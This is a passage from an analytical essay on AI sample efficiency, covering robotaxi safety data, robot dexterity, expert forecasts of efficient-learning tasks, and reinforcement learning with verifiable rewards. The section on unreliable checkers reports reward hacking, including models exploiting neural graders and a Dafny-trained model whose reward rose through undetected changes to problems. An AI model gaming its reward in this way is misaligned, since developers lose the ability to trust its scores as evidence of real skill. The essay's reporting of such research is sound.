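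This ratio exaggerates how slowly the software learned. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is a novice, and novices crash much more often than experienced drivers, while Waymo was trying to beat the average adult. Waymo also had to drive many miles just to find out whether its cars were safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets it serves have 0.23 crashes per million miles in which someone is seriously injured or killed. If a robotaxi were only as safe as that, its chance of driving M million miles without such a crash would be about

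e^(−0.23 × M)

This falls to 5% when M is about 13. A company therefore needs about 13 million miles without a serious crash before it can be 95% confident that its cars are safer than human drivers. That requirement applies however quickly the cars learned to drive, while a teenager only has to pass a short test to get a license.

### Forecasts from both sides

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be hard to automate. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to make sense of a stream of sights and sounds, using judgement that drivers can't fully put into words. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules behind that judgement.

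Levy and Murnane were writing about rules, not about how many examples a learner needs, so this isn't quite the efficiency argument. It is closer to the forecast that computers wouldn't master Go until 2035 because experts can't explain how they play, and it failed for a similar reason. Engineers didn't have to write down everything a driver knows about left turns, because networks learned much of it from data. Levy and Murnane gave no date, but Google announced in 2010 that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles with people ready to take over. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened its Phoenix service 16 years after their book.

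The optimists did give dates, and they missed them badly.

| Who | When | Forecast or goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | His 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence | Driverless rides covered only part of the Phoenix area when he turned 16 |
| Ford | 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel in a ride service by 2021 | Its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
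| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive took place by then |
| General Motors | 2017 | A large robotaxi service in 2019 | It started charging for driverless rides in 2022 and stopped funding the project in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026 |

Someone who distrusted these dates because cars learned so slowly would have made better forecasts than the companies did, but would have been wrong to expect no driverless taxis by 2026.

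A self-driving car that could handle most of a journey still had to learn a long list of rare situations, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, though the optimists seem to have assumed it was nearly finished. A car may meet each of these situations only a few times in millions of miles. Learning from a few examples would help most with them, so slow learning could plausibly have delayed self-driving cars by years.

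### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Their crash record is hard to compare fairly with that of human drivers because robotaxi companies must report even minor collisions, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported.

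The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, dealt with this by reading the reports. Its study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 2021 to 2024. IIHS discarded duplicate reports and incidents where the software wasn't driving, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. A crash in which an airbag went off always qualified, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left was not enough. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver. Over about 50 million miles, that gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. People fail to report some crashes that they should, so the study may understate Waymo's advantage.

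Waymo's own analysis focuses on injury crashes. It uses police records from the counties where Waymo operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. It also raises the human crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. The table shows injury crashes per million miles up to March 2026, alongside the institute's results for all reportable crashes.

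| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | IIHS, all reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% | |
| All areas | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% | −68% |

The two columns of differences are furthest apart for San Francisco and Austin. The institute had few miles from Austin, and the studies cover different years and count different kinds of crashes. When the institute counted only injury crashes, it found 81% fewer overall, almost the same as Waymo's result. The correction for unreported crashes doesn't explain the result. Without it, the human figure would be 3.91 × 0.68, or about 2.66, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower.

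Waymo's data imply that its cars had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. The cars do best at avoiding crashes at junctions and single-vehicle crashes. They do least well in rear-end collisions, where they have 48% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

These results compare Waymo's cars with an average human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that this average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. An attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says that the cities in its data get no significant snow. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so data from older miles may not show how today's cars perform.

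### Construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has had to stop twice. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo paused the rides in May 2026 because of how its cars handled construction zones. It brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. California called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

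Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports six recalls of Waymo's fleet, including one over flooded roads and one over stopped school buses. In some freeway incidents, the software reportedly failed to recognise a construction zone or gave priority to avoiding another hazard.

This is some of the best evidence that slow learning still limits driverless cars. Most people who drove into a closed lane once would be careful near cones afterwards. Waymo changed its software after the incidents in spring, but its cars still drove into closures in autumn. The evidence is indirect, though, because a system that learns quickly could make the same mistake if it had a badly chosen rule about which hazard matters more.

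### Why Tesla's extra data didn't put it ahead

Tesla has far more driving data than Waymo. Its customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised software by 2026, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. That is 500 times the distance Waymo had driven when it opened in Phoenix. Yet Tesla's robotaxis had covered only 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by late July 2026, and just over a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

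Tesla is now expanding quickly. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists seven cities, all in Texas or Florida, where Tesla's robotaxis run with no safety monitor in the car. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that the figure may include supervised driving. Tesla has also said that customers may be able to buy its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, by the end of 2026, but according to Dow's *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (2026), they wouldn't yet be able to use it.

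One possible reason is that Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Another is that a network learns less from watching someone drive than from practising. Understanding AI explains this with an experiment by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who trained a network to play a kart-racing video game by copying Ross. Ross rarely left the middle of the track, so the network never saw how to get back there. Whenever it drifted slightly, it was in an unfamiliar position, so it made a bigger mistake and eventually left the road. A million frames of Ross's driving worked no better than a few thousand.

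They then had Ross and the network take turns at the controls without warning. Ross corrected the network's latest mistakes, and the network trained on his corrections. By its third lap, it drove almost flawlessly.

Waymo's test drivers do something similar. They let the car drive, take over when it goes wrong and note why. Tesla's customers also take over, but often for other reasons, and those takeovers make up a larger share of the total as the software improves. Suppose a customer takes over every 10 miles for reasons unrelated to safety. If the software makes a mistake every mile, about 90% of takeovers are responses to a mistake, but this falls to about 1% if it makes one every 1,000 miles.

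So the number of miles driven is a poor measure of how much a car has had to learn from. Teenagers also get the more useful kind of practice, with an instructor beside them, which may be partly why they need so little.

### Practice on simulated roads

Simulation does for driving some of what self-play did for Go. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive, but the other cars in a recording ignore whatever the software does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a better method:

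1. The simulator sets up a situation, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway.
2. Waymo's software brakes or swerves, and the simulated traffic reacts.
3. A separate program, the Critic, looks for bad driving, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking.
4. Reinforcement learning uses this feedback to improve the software, and engineers study the hardest cases.

Waymo has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, at least a thousand times the distance it had driven on real roads by 2020. Its newest simulator is a learned world model that produces realistic camera and lidar data. Tesla has also built a learned simulator, using video from its customers' cars.

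A Go program practises with the exact rules of the game, but a driving simulator can only approximate how traffic behaves. If the simulator gets a road crew's behaviour slightly wrong, the car will learn to handle the simulated behaviour instead of the real one, even over a billion simulated miles. Waymo says it can't find every rare event on real roads and uses simulation to discover some of them first. The freeway incidents suggest that its simulations still miss some, or don't reproduce them well enough.

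### The computer in the car

The 2026 LessWrong essay that reports Tesla's mileage argues that the main limit is now the computer in the car. Both companies already train their cars in world models, so a lack of world models can't explain why the cars need so much data. The network that steers the car has to fit in that computer's memory. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes, which could hold about 32 billion parameters at four bits each if it held nothing else, and the brain has almost 5,000 times as many synapses.

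If driving follows a scaling law like the one for language models, a car's onboard computer limits its reliability, because the computer limits the size of the network and extra miles of data can't remove the error that comes from a small network. The essay suggests that fully solving self-driving might require better hardware.

Hardware does constrain the designers. Waymo trains large models, then trains smaller ones that fit in the car to imitate them. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk says a flaw in Tesla's older chip leaves it with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth, and about 4 million cars have the older chip.

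But size probably explains only part of the 40,000-fold gap. If the constants for text apply, extra size would reduce the data a compute-optimal network needs by a factor of only about seven. Size could then explain the whole gap only if the onboard network had trained on about 33,000 times the optimal amount of data. No one has shown a larger network in a data centre learning to drive from 20 hours of driving. A direct test would train networks of different sizes on the same data and compare how well they drive.

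### Does a limited service count as driving?

People who say that machines can't yet drive don't usually dispute Waymo's crash figures, but they argue that safety is only one part of driving well, since a parked car is safe. Waymo's cars stay within areas that it has mapped in detail, whereas a newly licensed teenager can drive in an unfamiliar city or on a freeway with roadworks, though perhaps not very well. The insurance institute says that no existing car can drive itself in all conditions.

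Remote staff can also step in when a car has a problem, which is why Reimer told Sataua, "It is not autonomous driving." Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, said on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that the companies had in a sense moved the driver to somewhere passengers can't see. California's updated rules also set standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

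Still, the cars do a job that people are paid to do. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. A taxi driver who refused to work in snow or on freeways would still be a driver. Maps give the car some of the local knowledge that a person gets from living in a city. The amount of remote help matters more. If each car needed its own remote worker, the service would have automated very little, but if one worker could support dozens of cars, it would have automated most of the labour.

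It makes more sense to score two skills separately. Machines can carry passengers on mapped city streets without snow, but they can't yet drive wherever a licensed adult can.

The gap claim is true for both driving and robots, even if a teenager's first 16 years count as practice. The persistence claim has held since LeCun's first version, about seven years ago. The necessity claim failed for city streets, where the companies made up for slow learning with simulation, maps, extra sensors and a lot of money. It remains open for driving everywhere, because a car would keep encountering situations missing from its training.

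The delay claim held up better here than for Go. Google started its project in 2009 and took 11 years to open a public driverless service in one area. After 17 years, the project still had no lasting freeway service. Slow learning probably caused some of that wait, but so did the cost of sensors, the need for permits and the miles of driving needed to prove that a car is safe.

### Robots and the 100,000-year gap

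Robots that handle objects are the most important unsettled case, because people do so much paid work by hand. In an August 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described a "100,000-year data gap", which is roughly how long a person would need to read the text that a large language model trains on. At 240 words a minute with no breaks, a person would read about 13 trillion words in that time. Robots have far less data, because the internet is full of text but has almost no records of the exact movements and forces that a hand uses.

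Goldberg doubted that the usual sources of data could fill the gap soon. Simulation works well for walking and acrobatics but much less well for handling objects. Online videos don't record precise three-dimensional movements. Remote operation, in which a person controls the robot to show it what to do, produces only an hour of data for each hour of work. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for some paid jobs, then collecting data while they work.

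The 10 billion miles from Tesla's customers are about 46,000 years of driving at 25 miles an hour, almost half of Goldberg's figure. Tesla could collect them because people were buying its cars anyway. The plan is harder to carry out with robots, because nobody has a fleet of that size. But Waymo opened a driverless service before Tesla did, with far less data, so robots may not need 100,000 years of data either. That figure is how long a person would take to read the text used to train language models, and an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of practice at a physical task such as folding laundry.

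Robots can also learn from other sources of data. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 on data from other robots and the internet, plus only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes. The model could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. The company's co-founder Sergey Levine told Patel that it aims to build models that could in principle control any robot for any task. Later that year the company Generalist AI said it had trained a model on 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of handling real objects.

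Patel thinks slow learning is the reason robots aren't already doing useful work everywhere. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points out that a person can learn to control almost any robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended tasks. Those few hours don't count a lifetime of using one's own hands, just as 20 hours of driving practice don't count what a driver learned in childhood. Still, if a person can do a job through a robot's cameras and motors, the robot's body is good enough for that job, and it needs a better controller.

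In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks instead attributes the problem to a lack of touch data. He argues that human skill with objects depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a person with numb fingertips struggles even to light a match. Companies were training robots mostly on video and recorded movements, which leave touch out. Brooks thinks engineers know how to capture sound and images in a form networks can learn from, but have no comparable tradition for touch.

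Unlike Patel, Brooks objects that the data is of the wrong kind, so even a very efficient learner would fail without a sense of touch. Remote operators often can't feel what the robot touches, and the jobs they still manage don't need the kind of touch Brooks describes. Operators tend to be slow and clumsy at delicate work, where his argument is strongest.

Researchers can test whether the robot or its learning is the obstacle by first having people attempt each job through the robot. If skilled operators can't do the job at a useful speed, the obstacle is the hardware or the missing sense of touch, and better learning alone won't remove it. If they can, and a network still fails after millions of hours of data, slow learning is the likely cause.

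A robot that worked reliably for months in unfamiliar homes, but had needed far more practice than a person, would refute the necessity claim for housework. If it had instead learned each new chore from a few demonstrations, it would refute the persistence claim. The test would have to count repairs and remote help, since a robot that calls a person whenever it gets stuck could look much more capable than it is.

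## What did AI researchers forecast about efficient learning?

Most of the forecasts examined so far are remembered because someone later quoted them, which favours striking mistakes. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. They avoided the bias towards striking mistakes by fixing the questions before anyone knew the answers and publishing the forecasts for every task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

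### Seven tasks that required efficient learning

Seven of the tasks restricted what the machine could learn from:

- "Defeat the best Go players" while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played".
- "Outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games", given "only 20 minutes of training play time and no game specific knowledge".
- Match a human novice at "a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones", with under ten minutes of play.
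- "See only one labeled image of a new object", then recognise it "in real world scenes, to the extent that a typical human can".
- "Correctly group images of previously unseen objects into classes", having trained on "a similar labeled dataset containing completely different classes".
- "Translate speech in a new language" using nothing in that language except "unlimited films with subtitles".
- Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, "using a single other document in both languages".

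The Go question gives Lee Sedol's 50,000 games for reference. Unlike the other questions, the film question limits the kind of data but not the amount.

Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows the median answers.

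| Task | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years (other half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go with a human number of games | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 10% |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40% |
| Random game after 10 minutes | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25% |
| Recognising an object from one image | 4.5 | 8 | 20 | 25% |
| Grouping unseen objects | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
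| New language from films | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30% |
| New language from one document | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20% |

One half gave Go a 90% chance within 19.5 years, while the other gave it only a 25% chance within 20. The ten-year chances in the last column add up to two of the seven tasks being achieved by mid-2026, while the other half's answers imply about four. So whether a task came late can depend on which half's forecast we use.

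### The 2023 review

In February 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked the forecasts of the researchers who had given their answers in years. Those researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved by then, and Rethink Priorities' reviewer judged that 10 had been.

The reviewer also calculated a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts given as probabilities:

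Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it happens and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

The researchers scored 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. Randomly swapping their forecasts between tasks gave 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks AI would be able to do first.

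The reviewer counted only one of the seven efficiency tasks, grouping unseen objects, as achieved. Applying the review's method to each kind of task separately gives the researchers a score of 0.08 on the efficiency tasks and 0.25 on the other 25, where lower is better. They did well on efficiency mainly because they gave five of the seven tasks a low chance of being achieved so soon, and none of those five was. They did worse on the rest because six tasks that the review scored as having a 10% chance had already been achieved.

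### Where judges disagreed

The writer Scott Alexander graded the same list for Asterisk later in 2023 and reached the same verdict on all seven efficiency tasks. Most of the disputes were about other tasks, but two affect the comparison.

One task was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, with no limit on practice. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) thought this was "more likely than not" already feasible, because of Agent57's results on the standard set of 57 games. There are hundreds of Atari games, but most of the 57 had been chosen at random from a longer list, so Grace expected the method to work on the others too. Both 2023 gradings listed the task as not achieved. Asterisk's version of the question mentions "the best human Atari players", a higher standard than professional testers.

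The other dispute was about writing simple Python code, such as a program that sorts a list. In the question, the system was "given only" a specification and several examples of lists being sorted. OpenAI's Codex could write such code, but it had trained on a lot of public code, including sorting programs. The Rethink Priorities reviewer counted the task as achieved, reasoning that the restriction applied only after training. If the restriction also covered training, this would be an eighth efficiency task, and Codex would have failed it.

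The question was about what a laboratory could do if it tried, but the reviewer counted only public achievements. In a comment, the reviewer guessed that leading laboratories would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of four unmet tasks if they had started a year earlier. The four included the Go task and the 20-minute Atari task. Some failures may therefore reflect a lack of interest.

### The verdicts in December 2026

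| Task | February 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Go with a human number of games | No | No |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | No | Doubtful |
| Random game after 10 minutes | No | Doubtful, though met for some simple games |
| Recognising an object from one image | No | Probably |
| Grouping unseen objects | Yes | Yes |
| New language from films | No | Doubtful |
| New language from one document | No | Doubtful, and not expected until 2036 |

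The Go verdict is the clearest failure. KataGo, one of the more efficient programs, played 84 times as many games as Lee.

Twenty minutes of Atari is about 18,000 actions, less than a fifth of what the Atari 100k test allows. With the full allowance, EfficientZero V2 beat a professional tester on 15 of 26 games. A novice is easier to beat, so 20 minutes might be enough, but the 26 games exclude some of the hardest Atari games. The date by which the researchers thought this task was 90% likely to be achieved passed in mid-2026.

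Leading models now work out the small games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people do. A randomly selected computer game would often be much faster and more complicated, so this only partly fulfills the third task.

Models have been able to learn visual tasks from a few example pictures since 2022, and one picture is probably enough for many objects by now. It is hard to be sure, because models are trained on much of the internet, which already includes most things a tester might show them.

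The film question is ambiguous about which language the actors speak. If they speak one the system already knows, the subtitles are translations and the task is fairly easy. If they speak the new language too, the system has to work out what the words mean from the pictures. The one-document task has a closer parallel in the Kalamang test, but the model in that test had a whole grammar book and roughly matched one learner, not a team of experts.

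AI systems have done better on the tasks that explicitly allowed earlier training on other objects or games than on the Go task, which counts every training game. This fits the earlier results for video games and language.

### Efficiency compared with performance

The other 25 tasks mainly required a level of performance. The table divides all 32 tasks by whether their 50% date had passed by February 2023 and uses the Rethink Priorities verdicts.

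| | Efficiency tasks | Performance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% date had passed | 1 of 2 achieved | 3 of 7 achieved |
| 50% date still to come | 0 of 5 achieved | 6 of 18 achieved |

Some tasks of both kinds came later than forecast, but only performance tasks came earlier. The researchers expected AI to take ten years to write simple Python code, and it took about five. They expected high school history essays to take seven years, and Alexander judged that AI could write good ones in 2023, as forecast.

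AI progressed in mathematics much faster than researchers expected. The median forecast for matching the best students in the Putnam competition was 35 years, or 2051. In a 2023 version of the survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat. In November 2026, one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI. The survey required a solution without further human input, so the proof may not strictly count. But Putnam problems are far easier, and AI has almost certainly passed that milestone about 25 years ahead of the forecast.

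Researchers expected AI to be able to do the 20-minute Atari task in five years and the Atari task with unlimited practice in ten. If Grace is right, the task with unlimited practice took less than four years, while the 20-minute task remains unproven after ten. Broad mastery thus seems to have arrived before quick learning, the reverse of what researchers expected, which is consistent with the failure of the necessity claim for Atari.

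But the subject of each task may explain much of the difference. Of the seven efficiency tasks, three are about games and none requires writing essays or code, where AI advanced fastest. Some performance tasks in slower areas were also late, such as folding laundry and beating the best players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating those players within six years, but it hadn't by 2023, perhaps because no major laboratory had seriously tried.

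The samples are also small. Each researcher saw four random tasks, so about 44 people saw each task, split between the two ways of asking. Only 19 people answered one version of the question about all Atari games, and 20 answered the other. With seven efficiency tasks, changing the verdict on one or two would noticeably alter the result.

### What later surveys found

AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 with 738 researchers. The table gives Asterisk's list of the years in which the median researcher expected a 50% chance.

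| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Go with a human number of games | 2024.5 | 2032 |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 |
| Random game after 10 minutes | 2026 | 2032 |
| Recognising an object from one image | 2024 | 2027 |
| Grouping unseen objects | 2020.5 | 2025 |
| New language from films | 2026 | 2028 |
| New language from one document | 2036 | 2032 |

The forecasts for these seven tasks moved later by a median of 4.5 years, compared with two years for the other 25. Researchers may have concluded that efficient learning was harder than it had seemed in 2016. But they also expected that AI would not be able to group unseen objects until 2025, although Alexander judged that it had already done so in 2021, so many were probably not following progress on each task closely.

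*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates per task. Across the 32 tasks, forecasts moved an average of one year earlier than in 2022. The paper names the 20-minute Atari task as one that would require substantial progress in sample efficiency, and respondents gave it at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. Among the researchers who answered in years, the film task was the only one of the seven with a statistically significant change in the expected wait, which fell by about 2.7 years.

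Larger samples make the median forecast more precise but not more accurate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes the forecasts as rough estimates. Alexander suspects that respondents partly choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for the task's difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. The Atari forecasts fit this suspicion, since researchers put the 20-minute task five years away in both 2016 and 2022.

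## How did machines gain skills despite learning slowly?

A learner's skill depends on how much it learns from each example and how many examples it has. Machines learn less from each example but can process vastly more of them. The necessity claim failed for Go, Atari, everyday objects, English speech and grammar because developers found abundant, easily obtained examples. The claim is much more likely to hold where nobody can find such a supply.

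### Five substitutes for efficient learning

| Substitute | What it needs | Where developers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated practice | Exact rules or a good simulator | Self-play in Go, simulated driving |
| Recorded human behaviour | A large archive | Text, captioned pictures, transcribed speech |
| Automatic checking of answers | A reliable checker | Mathematics, programming |
| Paid expert examples | Money and willing experts | Law, consulting, office work |
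| Transfer from pretraining | A task related to the training data | New puzzles, some robot tasks |

Developers usually combine different sources of training data. A language model first learns from an archive of text, then from experts' examples, then from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers.

It can be hard to predict whether a task is related enough to the training data for transfer to work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model controlled a robot by choosing where the robot's hand should move next. On tasks that depend on memory, the model succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts, while the best system trained for that test succeeded in 60.8%. But when six leading models controlled a robot in a different way on another set of tasks, their success rates ranged from 0% to 44%.

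### Trial and error with checkable answers

Automatic checking has become one of the most important substitutes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how it works. The company started with a pretrained language model and trained it like this:

1. The model receives a question that a program can mark, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming task with tests.
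2. It writes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. A program grades the attempts. It compares the final answer with the right one, or runs the code on the tests. Following the required format also earns some reward.
4. The training software compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

   advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

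5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
6. The improved model moves on to new questions.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An attempt may be thousands of tokens long, but its advantage is a single number that applies to all of them. The model therefore gets no information about which line of its reasoning was good, and this is a large part of why it needs so many attempts.

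DeepSeek trained a model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's. The model studied no human solutions during this stage, though its pretraining text probably contained many.

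If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. So the method works only on problems that the model can already solve occasionally. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Attempts per problem | If p is 1% | If p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% |
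| 512 | 99% | 40% |

The number of attempts a model makes at each problem varies widely in published work. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) used eight, and DeepSeek used 16. In *BroRL* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues took a small model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per problem, and found that it improved again with 512. Patel's description of "hundreds to thousands" of attempts per task fits the upper end of published practice.

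These numbers, like those for self-play, don't establish the minimum a machine needs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that existing methods discard each attempt after one use and treat good and bad attempts too similarly.

### What happens when the checker is unreliable

A model trained in this way learns to do whatever earns a high grade, which may not be what its developers wanted. In large-scale training, a model tends to find answers that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek used fixed rules to grade answers to reasoning problems because models can exploit neural networks used as graders.

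No fixed rule can decide whether a general answer is helpful, so DeepSeek trained a neural grader on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge helpfulness. DeepSeek used this kind of grading only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Even a strict checker can miss some forms of cheating. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with software for proving that a program meets its specification. The model's reward kept rising on the training problems, but its results on unseen problems stopped keeping pace. The paper warns that reward can rise for several reasons besides skill, including changes to the problem itself that the checks against cheating don't catch.

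### Paying experts

Most office work has no answer key, so AI companies pay experts to write examples and marking schemes. The marking schemes break a judgement such as "this is a good market analysis" into points that are easier to check. The examples help when a model's attempts would otherwise all fail, because a model that has studied a few good solutions is more likely to produce one itself.

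The work can be specialised. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes job advertisements seeking people to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Several businesses recruit these experts. Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and its rival Scale $870 million, according to *Feeding the machine*. Another, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build AI models, and about two-thirds of the total went to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The contractors' share, about $410 million, would pay for a million hours of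 work even if everyone earned the lawyers' $400 an hour. The actual number is probably much higher, since many experts earn less.

### Why an expensive training run can pay

A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has computers for. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of training for some job, while a model needs 10 million hours, 10,000 times as much. If the model serves a million users, that training comes to only 10 hours per user.

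Now suppose an hour of training costs $50 for the person and an hour of practice costs $2 for the model. Training the person costs $50,000 and training the model costs $20 million, or $20 per user. The number of trained people the model has to replace before it becomes the cheaper option is

10,000 × ($2 / $50) = 400

If 10,000 copies of a machine practise at the same time and pool what they learn, they can complete 10 million hours of practice in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

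These numbers are only illustrative, and they overstate the model's value in some ways. Answering one question a week for each of a million people may replace very few trained workers. Each session also costs money to run, and the company has to pay for more training whenever the job changes.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the business can work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same period. But he also puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so it is counting on revenue to keep growing fast.

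Expert data is cheap by comparison. Mercor received about $560 million from all its AI customers in those six months, around 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure.

### Skills that lack a substitute

The necessity claim is most plausible for skills where all five substitutes are weak, such as handling rare events. An archive contains few of these events, and a model can practise one repeatedly only if somebody thinks to simulate it and gets the details right. Robotaxis' trouble with construction zones may be an example.

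Machines can't practice on DeepSeek's scale when each attempt is expensive or dangerous. If each attempt were a laboratory experiment costing $1,000, 5.3 million attempts would cost $5.3 billion. If an attempt could injure a patient, the method would be unacceptable whatever the budget.

Running more copies of a model doesn't fully solve the problem of slow feedback. Each of DeepSeek's 10,400 steps started from the model that the previous step had produced. That many steps would take 14 months if every attempt took an hour, and 867 years if every attempt were a month-long project. Developers could use fewer, larger steps, or split a project into parts that they can grade sooner. Splitting works well for software, where a program can test each part, but less well for a business strategy, whose early stages may look fine whether or not it will succeed.

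Copying a model does less to make up for slow learning when the knowledge is particular to one workplace. If the model in the example needed its 10 million hours of practice to learn the habits of a single firm with 50 users, that would be 200,000 hours per user, or 200 times what a person needs. Little of this knowledge is on the internet, and the only experts are the firm's own staff. To serve such a firm well, a model has to learn most of this knowledge on the job.

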